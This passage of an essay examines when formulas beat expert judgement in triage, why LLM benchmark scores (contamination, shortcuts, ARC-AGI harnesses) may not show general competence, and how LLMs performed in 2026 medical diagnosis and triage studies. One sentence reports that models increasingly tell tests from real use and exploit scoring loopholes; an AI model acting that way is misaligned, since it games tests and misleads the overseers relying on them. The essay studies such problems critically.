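The last row shows a doctor who saw someone collapse from blood loss that morning. She is still thinking about circulation when she examines A, but has returned to her usual priorities when she examines B. She ranks the two patients in the wrong order even though she used the best possible weights for one of them, while a colleague who used the worst weights in the table for both would have ranked them correctly.

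Equal weights sometimes rank patients in the wrong order. If A had scored 8 and 2, and B 5 and 6, the best weights would put A first by 18 to 16, while equal weights would put B first by 11 to 10. But this tends to happen with patients whose totals are close. Dawes notes that if two signs are unrelated, a total that doubles the first and a total that doubles the second still have a correlation of 0.80. By the same arithmetic, totals from equal weights and the best weights in this example have a correlation of about 0.95.

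Psychologists have also built formulas that imitate a particular expert. They find the weights that best reproduce her past judgements, then apply the formula to new cases. In a study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinical psychologists used personality tests to tell which patients were psychotic and which neurotic, and for 26 of them the imitation was more accurate than the psychologist. The experts may have applied their principles unevenly, but their sense of how much each fact should count also added little. When Dawes and a colleague chose weights at random, keeping only whether each fact raised or lowered the score, the random formulas did about as well as the imitations.

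In a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, scored what they saw on a set of scales, and rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the doctors' own scores did predict survival. The comparison is slightly unfair to the doctors, who were rating severity rather than forecasting survival, although a severity rating is not much use to a patient if it is unrelated to survival.

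The model depended on the doctors, who knew what to look for in a biopsy and could recognise it. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and recording the relevant facts but bad at combining them. A formula therefore replaces only part of an expert's work.

### Chest pain at Cook County Hospital

Emergency doctors have to combine facts in this way whenever somebody arrives with chest pain. According to *Evaluation of the Patient with Acute Chest Pain* (Lee and Goldman, 2000), about a quarter of the heart attack patients they mistakenly send home die soon afterwards, at least twice as many as would die if admitted. But admitting a patient needlessly takes up a monitored bed that somebody else may need.

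Lee Goldman and his colleagues used records of 15,358 patients to develop and check a rule that predicts major heart complications within 72 hours. The doctor first reads the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. If it shows signs of a new heart attack, the patient is at high risk, with a more than 16% chance of complications. If not, the doctor looks for signs of ischaemia, too little blood reaching the heart muscle. She then counts three risk factors: a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) below 110, crackling sounds above the base of both lungs, and heart disease known to be unstable.

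A patient whose ECG shows ischaemia is at high risk with two or more of these factors and at intermediate risk (about 8%) with fewer. A patient whose ECG shows neither warning is at intermediate risk with two or more factors, low risk (about 4%) with one, and very low risk (under 1%) with none.

If the grey woman in the waiting room had a normal ECG, clear lungs, no history of heart disease and a blood pressure of 105, the rule would put her risk at about 4%. If her blood pressure were 115, her risk would be under 1%. The rule doesn't include her colour, her sweating or her husband's behaviour.

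Goldman had earlier published a different flowchart, for detecting heart attacks, and tested it against doctors' decisions to admit patients to coronary care. The flowchart detected 88% of the heart attacks and the doctors 87.8%. It also correctly cleared 74% of the patients who were not having one, against 71% for the doctors, so it would have led to slightly fewer unnecessary admissions.

Doctors at Cook County Hospital, a large public hospital in Chicago, tried the later rule in practice. In *Performance and potential impact of a chest pain prediction rule* (1999), Reilly and colleagues first applied it on paper to 207 patients whom doctors had admitted without it. The rule would have sent 65 fewer of them to telemetry units, where staff monitor the heart continuously, and none of those 65 had a major complication.

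The hospital then trained its emergency doctors and made an adapted version of the rule the standard of care. *Impact of a clinical decision rule on hospital triage of patients* (2002) compares the original 207 patients with 1,008 the hospital admitted after the change. Among patients who had no major complications, doctors kept 36% out of cardiac beds, up from 21%. Among those who had complications, doctors put 33 of 35 in cardiac beds, compared with eight of nine before, according to the raw counts in *Decision Rule Improves Cardiac Triage* (2003).

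The rule clearly freed beds, but the evidence that it did so safely is weaker. There were so few complications that the results are compatible with anything from an 11-point fall in safety to a 39-point rise. The two groups being compared also came to the hospital more than two years apart, and other things may have changed in between. Washington University Emergency Medicine's *Critical Review Form* (2019) gives complication rates of 6% in the low-risk group and 4% in the moderate-risk group, the reverse of what the rule predicts. The rule was much better at identifying the safest patients, of whom only 0.8% had complications, and the whole gain in efficiency came from them.

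The trial compared doctors who had the rule with doctors who did not, so it did not test the rule as a replacement for doctors. Doctors used the rule for 83% of the patients, and the form had a space in which to explain any departure from its recommendation. The philosophers Bishop and Trout claim that experts would sometimes do better to hand their cases to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve". A child could count Goldman's risk factors, but someone with medical training would first have to read the ECG and listen to the lungs.

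### The broken leg

Meehl knew that a good formula can be obviously wrong about a particular case. In his best-known example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, as he does nearly every week. Then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula, but a sensible person who knew about this one would drop the prediction.

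The Cook County rule for assessing heart patients did not account for their other illnesses. Reilly and colleagues found that 27% of the patients whom the rule placed at very low risk had other illnesses that required hospital treatment. The rule may have been right about their hearts, but a doctor who took "very low risk" to mean that a patient could go home would have sent seriously ill people away.

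Letting experts overrule a simple rule helps only if they can recognise real exceptions. Suppose a rule for admitting patients is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a doctor overrules it in ten. If three of her changes correct a mistake and seven introduce one, the number of correct decisions falls to 86. She may still have done the right thing if the three were heart attacks that the rule had missed and the seven were patients who only spent an unnecessary night in hospital. Many comparisons of rules and experts only count right and wrong answers, so they can't settle whether changes like hers do more good than harm.

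People also tend to see reasons to override a formula where there are none. Dawes describes a veterans' hospital that stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors. As far as Dawes and Goldberg knew, nobody had ever found a clinician who made fewer errors.

Designers can add an exception to a formula once somebody has thought of it, but they cannot anticipate every exception. An LLM can respond to any fact in the notes, even one that no designer expected. However, it may overlook the fact's importance, as GPT-4o did with the dead cat.

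### Where intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had spent much of his studying its successes. They worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. Her surroundings must contain cues that reliably indicate what is happening or about to happen, and she must have had enough chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

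An expert's confidence is poor evidence that her judgement is accurate. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as confident about new candidates.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

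Fire command meets both conditions fairly well. A burning building often shows signs before it collapses, and a commander soon finds out whether he read them correctly. Klein and his colleagues found that commanders usually thought of only one plan, rather than comparing two as the researchers had expected. A commander recognised the kind of fire, imagined how his plan would go, and changed it if he foresaw a problem. This works only for fires that resemble earlier ones. Kahneman and Klein's counterexample is a skyscraper in which the heat shielding around the structural supports is unexpectedly damaged, a situation no firefighter has had the chance to learn to recognise.

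Triage meets the conditions only in part. Kahneman and Klein count medicine among the fairly regular fields, and a nurse quickly learns what severe breathlessness looks like because such patients get worse in front of her. She gets much less feedback on patients who go home and die a week later in another town. Her intuition may therefore be excellent for some patients and poor for others, and it will feel the same to her in both cases. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. An earlier review by James Shanteau listed nurses and physicians both among the professions with real expertise and among those without it.

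Experienced judgement does worst at long-range prognosis. How long a patient with cancer will live depends on many weak cues, and the doctor may not learn the outcome for years, if ever. The Hodgkin's specialists' ratings fit this pattern. A formula has an advantage because it can be built from weak cues found in hundreds of old records and applies them the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein add that algorithms do better at the opposite extreme, where everything is so predictable that the main danger is a lapse of attention, as with driverless airport trains. In both settings, people must be able to measure the outcome, collect enough similar cases and choose the right facts to include, and conditions must not change so much that the formula goes out of date.

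This makes it hard to maintain that life-and-death decisions always require experience. For some of them, a simple sum is at least as good as a specialist's judgement, and an algorithm can calculate it without any feel for patients. The case against machines is stronger when a patient's most important symptom is on nobody's list, or when a fire behaves like no other. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise such cases as a mark of real expertise, though they also warn that experts are bad at telling their sound intuitions from their faulty ones. The 136 studies and the Cook County results don't show how often experienced people correctly spot an exception, how often they imagine one, or whether a machine could do better.

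## Why does success at one task not show general competence?

Employers usually rightly expect a person who passes the exam that nurses have to pass to be able to do the rest of a nurse's job, but they rely on facts about people that may not hold for a machine. People are much quicker to generalize in this way about a large language model than about Goldman's chest-pain rule. Nobody who sees that rule sort heart patients well concludes that it could run an emergency department.

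### What an exam takes for granted

A nursing exam covers only a small sample of what a nurse needs to know, but it is still useful because human abilities tend to be correlated. The British psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers found the same pattern across many kinds of mental test. Students also cannot memorise everything written about nursing, so one who answers 200 questions correctly can probably answer others that the examiners might have chosen.

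Medical exams don't test abilities that every human candidate has, such as noticing that a patient has fallen off his chair. An LLM could pass the same exam without being able to notice this.

The more unsuitable candidates pass an exam, the less an employer should rely on a pass. Suppose 1,000 candidates sit an exam, 500 of them have the wider competence the employer wants, and 475 of those 500 pass.

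| Share of the incompetent who pass | Competent candidates who pass | Incompetent candidates who pass | Chance that a candidate who passed is competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 475 | 50 | 90% |
| 50% | 475 | 250 | 66% |
| 90% | 475 | 450 | 51% |

In the last row, passing the exam barely raises the chance that the candidate is competent above the original 50%. More exams with the same weakness add little. A candidate who passed ten of them would have only a 63% chance of being competent, and that figure assumes the results are independent. A machine that has memorised the answers to one exam may well have memorised the answers to the others.

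Employers have long experience of how nurses who passed a test perform at work, but nobody knows how often a machine without wider competence would pass one. Researchers have found several ways in which this can happen.

### Questions the machine has already seen

Researchers usually measure LLMs with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method of scoring. Many benchmarks are public, so an LLM's training text may include the questions and answers, a problem called contamination. Contamination has probably raised scores over time on GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) notes that models do significantly worse on new problems of the same kind. This gap can arise without any cheating, because when many teams try to raise their scores on the same benchmark, they keep the methods that happen to suit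 it.

Keeping test questions secret helps, but less than it used to. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Official scores for this test and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, come from puzzles that developers never see.

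*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, explains how a developer could get round this. A model generates similar puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, little in the secret puzzles is new to the model. The foundation believes something like this happened with both tests, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC or any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the colour code in ARC puzzles. Its training data evidently included ARC puzzles, though this doesn't show how much they raised its score.

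### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A system can also score well by using a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answers in the available data but fails elsewhere. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and his colleagues, describes the best-known medical example, from the 1990s. Researchers trained several models on pneumonia patients' records to predict who would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, which produced readable rules, learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

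Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But in the hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. A hospital that used the model, which had learned this pattern, to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

The most accurate model was a neural network. The researchers decided not to use it on patients, since it had probably learned the same pattern about asthma and nobody could read its weights to see what else it had learned. Testing it on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. By 2015 Caruana and his colleagues had a method that showed how much each fact contributed to a prediction. They found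 the asthma pattern again, along with similar ones for heart disease and chest pain, and doctors could then correct them.

A shortcut may do no harm as long as new cases resemble the old ones, but it fails under distribution shift, when the cases a system is used on differ from those it was trained or tested on. In 2018 John Zech and his colleagues reported on a network that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospitals. About 34% of X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, but only about 1% from the other. They found that a network could identify an X-ray's hospital almost perfectly, so it could score well partly by recognising the hospital instead of the disease.

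The network scored an X-ray with pneumonia higher than one without 93% of the time on new X-rays from the two original hospitals, but only 82% of the time on X-rays from a third. A buyer who had seen only the first figure would have expected the network to work better at the third hospital than it did.

### Whether the test measures the ability

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can lack construct validity even if its questions are secret and can't be answered through shortcuts. Bean and colleagues worked with 29 experts to review 445 LLM benchmarks from leading research conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of these definitions were contested. Just over half of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only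 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths competition that students sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how it would handle larger numbers. A nursing exam has a similar weakness if it describes each patient in a tidy paragraph, because someone has already noticed what matters and written it down, which is much of a triage nurse's job.

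The review ended with papers from 2024 and excluded benchmarks that companies had released without peer review, so it may not describe the tests behind the latest announcements. Two reviewers assessing the same paper also agreed only moderately well. But other researchers have found direct signs of the same problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites several studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed LLMs' scores, although changing the names would not matter to someone who understood the arithmetic.

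Anyone who relies on a test result also assumes that the system will behave in use as it did during testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the scoring. A nurse may also take more care while an inspector is watching, but her manager can judge her by the work she has done on other days.

### The successful first step

In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. One of the project's leaders expected practical translation within about five years. In 1966 a committee advising the US government saw no prospect of useful machine translation soon.

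The Israeli philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, identified a mistake that became known as the fallacy of the successful first step. People assume that a machine that can do the easy part of a task is much of the way to doing the rest. Hubert Dreyfus applied this criticism to AI as a whole. He liked his brother Stuart's comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to have made progress towards the moon.

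In 1960 Bar-Hillel argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible, using the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for his toy box. A translator has to know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen, and he believed that no program could use such knowledge. LLMs now routinely translate sentences like this, but the method behind them, training networks on huge amounts of text, owes little to the six rules of 1954. It is therefore a fallacy to infer from an early success that the remaining steps are easy, though they may still be possible.

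### Testing for abilities instead of tasks

In a 2017 review, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo distinguished two ways of testing AI. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does a particular job, which suits a system built for that job. Ability-oriented evaluation is meant to estimate a more general ability, which would also predict how well the system does at tasks nobody has tried yet.

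An ability-oriented test of recognising sick patients would vary what makes the task hard, such as the number of people in the room, the rarity of the illness or the amount of missing information, to find where the system begins to fail. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) sketch an evaluation method meant to predict performance at particular tasks and also describe abilities in general terms, so that people can compare systems as different as a drone swarm and a network that reads medical images.

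In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet rejected skill as the measure of intelligence because, he argued, a developer can achieve almost any level of skill at a single task with enough data or built-in knowledge. He instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knows, how much experience it needs and how far the new tasks differ from the old.

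Suppose two systems detect a lung disease equally well, but one learned from 500,000 X-rays and the other from 500. The difference doesn't matter to a hospital that only wants to detect this disease, but it matters a great deal when a new disease appears and doctors have only 500 X-rays of it. Learning efficiently is still only part of general competence. Much of a nurse's value to her patients lies in what she already knows, however long it took her to learn it.

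### Signs of a more general ability

There is some evidence that LLMs' abilities are correlated too. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 LLMs on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, much as Spearman's pupils had. If a model does well in mathematics, we should therefore expect more of its reading.

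Kearns argues that such correlations may mostly reflect the size of the models. Among children aged four to 12, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Similarly, larger LLMs do better at most things. When Kearns built a statistical model that treated size separately, the dominant factor behind the scores disappeared. This makes it doubtful that the factor is a single ability like general intelligence, but if a larger model is better at most tasks, its users still benefit.

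Another limitation, more important for decisions about patients, is that a correlation shows how models rank against each other, not how good any of them is. Even if the LLM with the best maths results were always the best at triage, it could score 99% in maths and only 40% in triage. The correlations also cover only what researchers have tested. If every LLM were very bad at noticing that a patient had gone quiet, written tests would not show it.

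Stronger evidence comes from tests whose designers tried to prevent narrow skill from succeeding. The winner of a 2020 competition on ARC-AGI-1 solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Entrants to the ARC competitions use much smaller systems but are catching up. The 2025 winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, while four teams passed 85% in 2026, according to Faisal's (2026) news report *ARC Prize 2026*. Contamination may explain some of these gains, which is one reason the foundation replaced the puzzles with games.

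### ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, a player gets an unfamiliar game on a coloured grid, with no instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the foundation deliberately made the secret games different from the public ones.

The score rewards learning in few moves, in keeping with Chollet's definition. For each level, the foundation divides the number of moves a typical successful person needed by the number the AI system needed, and squares the result. If the person needed 10 moves, a system that took 20 would get 25% and one that took 50 would get 4%. Later levels count for more.

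When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5%. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September using ARC Prize's standard software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With different software, Astra scored 99.9%. It kept notes on each game in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. With the different software and its highest effort setting, it needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. These results are hard to explain as simple recall of stored answers.

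The software around a model, called a harness, determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers between steps. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness preserved its earlier reasoning and summarised the history when it grew too long. The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the other harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its best score with the standard one.

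In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applies the distinction linguists draw between performance and competence to comparisons of people and machines. A tired speaker may garble a sentence although she knows the grammar, so her performance falls short of her competence. Firestone argues that a machine may likewise fail because of how people test it, and that researchers should put people and machines under comparable limits before comparing them.

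OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 13.3% on the public games when the harness discarded its private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves as the record grew. It scored 38.3% when the harness kept the reasoning and summarised the record. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but a person who forgot her plan after every move would probably play badly too.

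A harness can also make a model look more able than it is. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games. With one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. In the first game, the people who designed the harness had supplied much of the intelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rejects harnesses built for the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use. Astra's second harness used such settings, so Astra's 99.9% with it is a reasonable measure of what the model can do in these games when it has a good memory. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under comparable conditions.

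The gap also shows that a score applies to a model together with its software. A hospital that chose Astra because of the 99.9%, and then ran it in a program that discarded its reasoning, would be using a different system from the one that got that score.

### What the games leave out

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It notes that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of the real world. The games also do not involve dealing with people who may be frightened or evasive.

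The foundation says that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each one completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A triage nurse with that score could still be excellent at her job, so Astra's higher score hardly shows that it would do the job better.

Training aimed at this kind of game may have raised some of the scores. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than its predecessor on a Witness game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though his results cannot show what data Anthropic used. Astra also came out after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, but nobody has shown that such training explains its score.

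At launch, Astra had improved greatly at learning unfamiliar games, but not similarly across other kinds of work. TNW reports that it scored 61 on the version of Artificial Analysis's broad index used at the time, the same as the model it replaced. It guessed far less often when it didn't know a fact, but it did worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

A low score on such a test can also mislead. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI". If designers choose tasks because machines fail at them, the failures don't show how machines would do on tasks that weren't chosen this way. The 0.5% score in March 2026 was no better a measure of general competence than the 99.9% score in September.

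### Uneven abilities

Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of general-purpose AI "jagged". The leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet they struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in long tasks. These examples date from 2025, and newer models may have overcome some of these weaknesses. But at the time, a system's success in the Olympiad was a poor guide to whether it could count the people in a waiting room.

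According to *ARC-AGI-3*, performance is uneven because LLMs that reason step by step do well where their training covered the subject thoroughly and their answers can be checked exactly, as in programming. If this is right, progress in mathematics is a poor guide to progress at the checkpoint, where answers often cannot be checked this way. The paper says human reasoning, by contrast, does not depend on knowledge of the subject. That is hard to accept, because doctors reason much better about medicine than about engines, and Kahneman and Klein found that professionals are often good at one part of their own job and poor at another.

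People's abilities are also uneven, but in familiar ways. Hospital staff know that a brilliant surgeon may be a poor manager, and that she can still count the people in a room. With an AI system, they may not know which simple abilities to check.

A hospital can avoid this problem by giving the system a bounded task and testing it on that task, instead of inferring its ability from other tasks. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) doubt that this works for general-purpose AI. If a tool does only one thing, such as matching faces, evidence from one police force is useful to another because the task stays the same. A general-purpose model has no fixed task, and people often disagree about what counts as a good answer. They extend this criticism to specialised products built on such models, because they think these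 products only appear narrow.

If a hospital uses an LLM only to assign one of five urgency categories to specified kinds of patient, staff can count its errors as they would a formula's, at least where they later learn which category was right. But they have to count them on patients like their own, in the software the hospital will use. They can't infer from the LLM's maths medals and game scores how many people it would leave waiting too long.

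## How well do medical test scores predict performance in care?

Researchers have tested computers on difficult diagnostic cases since the 1950s, and LLMs now solve most of these cases. But a correct diagnosis doesn't help a patient by itself. Somebody first has to collect the facts and give them to the model. The model has to work out what is wrong and how urgent it is, and then a doctor or the patient has to understand the advice and act on it in time.

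Three studies from early 2026 tested different parts of this process. In one, a model identified emergency patients' illnesses more often than two experienced doctors did. In another, a chatbot usually advised a patient with a dangerous asthma attack to see a doctor within two days instead of going to hospital at once. In the third, people who consulted chatbots about an illness did no better than people who didn't.

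### Naming the illness from written records

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, compared two versions of o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024, with hundreds of doctors, most of whom had answered the same questions in earlier studies. The best-known test used 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78% of cases and had it at the top in 52%. Some of these cases may have been in o1's training text, but it scored 73.5% on those published after its training data ended and 79.8% on older ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

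In five cases about how to manage a patient, o1's median score was 89%, against 34% for doctors using their usual reference sources. On six cases that had never been public, it scored 97% against the doctors' 74%, though six cases are too few to rule out luck. Another test gave o1 and doctors the first information available about each patient and counted how many of the illnesses that a doctor must not miss they listed as possible diagnoses. This is probably the case test most relevant to life-and-death decisions, and o1 did not do significantly better than the doctors on it.

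The researchers then used the records of 76 real patients from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital. They gave o1 and two senior doctors the same text from three points in each patient's stay, and each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors scored the lists without being told who had written them, and usually said they couldn't tell. The table gives the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

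| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After an emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was correct for 51 of the 76 patients, and the two doctors for 42 and 38. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures, but a standard calculation puts the 95% intervals at about 56% to 77% for o1, 44% to 66% for the first doctor and 39% to 61% for the second. The intervals overlap, but this is weaker evidence against a real difference when all three judged the same patients. The researchers' own analysis found significant differences at the first two points but not at admission, where o1 was correct for only two more patients than the first doctor.

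*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, says that the team chose patients at random from those admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care during a two-week period. (The researchers dropped the word "superhuman" before publication.) A doctor had therefore already judged every patient in the sample too ill to go home. The study cannot show whether o1 would notice a heart attack in a patient whom doctors were about to discharge, or how many false alarms it would raise in a waiting room where most people have nothing seriously wrong.

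The model also relied on what a nurse wrote down. The text from triage included her note, her rating of the patient's urgency and a presumptive diagnosis. If a woman with indigestion looked grey and was sweating, o1 could have used this only if the nurse had recorded it. The two doctors never saw the patients either, so the comparison is fair as a test of reading, but doctors in an emergency department can also look at the patient and ask more questions.

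Several researchers made similar points in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (2026). Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to a press release that described the results as "emergency room decisions", because o1 had offered second opinions and not managed anyone's care. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that the paper doesn't analyse which patients o1 got wrong, so its errors might be concentrated among old people or those with unusual symptoms. Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept. They point out that emergency doctors often have to decide how urgent a case is, where to send the patient and what to do immediately, rather than find the exact diagnosis.

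### From the illness to the right degree of urgency

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for questions about health. Two days later Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well it judged how urgently patients needed care. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), used vignettes, which are short written descriptions of invented patients. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests.

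They then varied four details of each vignette: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether something in the text made the symptoms sound less serious, and whether the patient would find it hard to get care. This produced 16 versions of each of the 60 vignettes, or 960 in all. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each. Three doctors had already used published guidelines to choose the right answers, and had agreed very closely. They accepted two neighbouring levels for half the vignettes, and only one for the other half, which the researchers called clear cases. The table shows the results for the clear cases.

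| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, which ChatGPT Health did in more than half of the responses in the last row. Reports disagree about how often it made the opposite error. The rate was 64.8% for people who could stay at home, according to the study's tables. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* rounds this to 65%, while Healthcare Brew (2026) gives 64%. The abstract, which University of Nebraska Medical Center reproduces, puts 35% after the word "failures", but 35% is the share of correct answers. Across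 all the clear cases, ChatGPT Health rated 24.8% too urgent.

The under-triage figure comes from only two scenarios, so it doesn't describe emergencies in general. In one, a 36-year-old had asthma, and ChatGPT Health rated the case too low in 28 of 32 responses. In the other, a 23-year-old had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that occurs when the body lacks insulin, and the chatbot rated the case too low in five of 32. One of the journal's reviewers objected that changing race, gender and other details barely affected most answers, so the researchers hadn't really tested the chatbot 960 times.

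In response to the reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across the six scenarios, it under-triaged the patient in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Even this figure has little general meaning, because the researchers chose the scenarios and tested the last four almost three weeks after the others, by which time OpenAI may have changed the model.

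The errors are more informative than the percentages because they show that ChatGPT Health could recognise a warning sign or an illness and still misjudge its urgency. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours, and four uses of an inhaler had helped only partly. In the version with measurements, the patient's blood carbon dioxide was slightly high, which in an asthma attack can mean that breathing is about to fail. ChatGPT Health recognised this as a warning sign, but still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours because the patient could speak in full sentences. In the ketoacidosis case, it correctly named the illness even in responses that chose the wrong level of urgency. Those responses would have counted as correct in a test that scored only the diagnosis, as the Boston experiment did.

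Test results sometimes made the advice worse. All five errors on ketoacidosis occurred when the vignette included test results, some of which were reassuringly normal. But for people who could stay at home, test results raised the share of correct answers from 5% to 66%. When borderline cases included comments that played down the symptoms, as a husband answering for his wife might do, 13% of responses departed from the chatbot's usual advice, compared with 3% without such comments. Nearly all of its answers still stayed within the range the doctors accepted. The researchers found no significant effect of race or gender, but there were too few errors to rule out a large one.

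The chatbot also had to rate its confidence in each answer, and its ratings averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. Across different versions of the same case, its confidence did not predict whether it was right. A clinic could not have used these ratings to decide which answers a nurse should check.

### Alerts about suicide

ChatGPT sometimes shows a banner with a crisis line number when a user mentions suicidal thoughts. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether it appeared in seven scenarios about such thoughts, again with and without measurements and in 16 versions. It appeared in only 41 of 224 responses. In one scenario, where the patient had thought of a specific method, the banner always appeared when the text gave only symptoms but never when it also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger.

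The researchers also concluded that the banner appeared more often when patients had no specific method in mind, even though those with a method are at greater risk. The evidence for this is weaker. Among patients with active suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 23 of 96 responses for those without a method and 16 of 96 for those with one, and all 23 came from a single scenario. The tables do show that the banner did not appear reliably.

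### How the format changes the result

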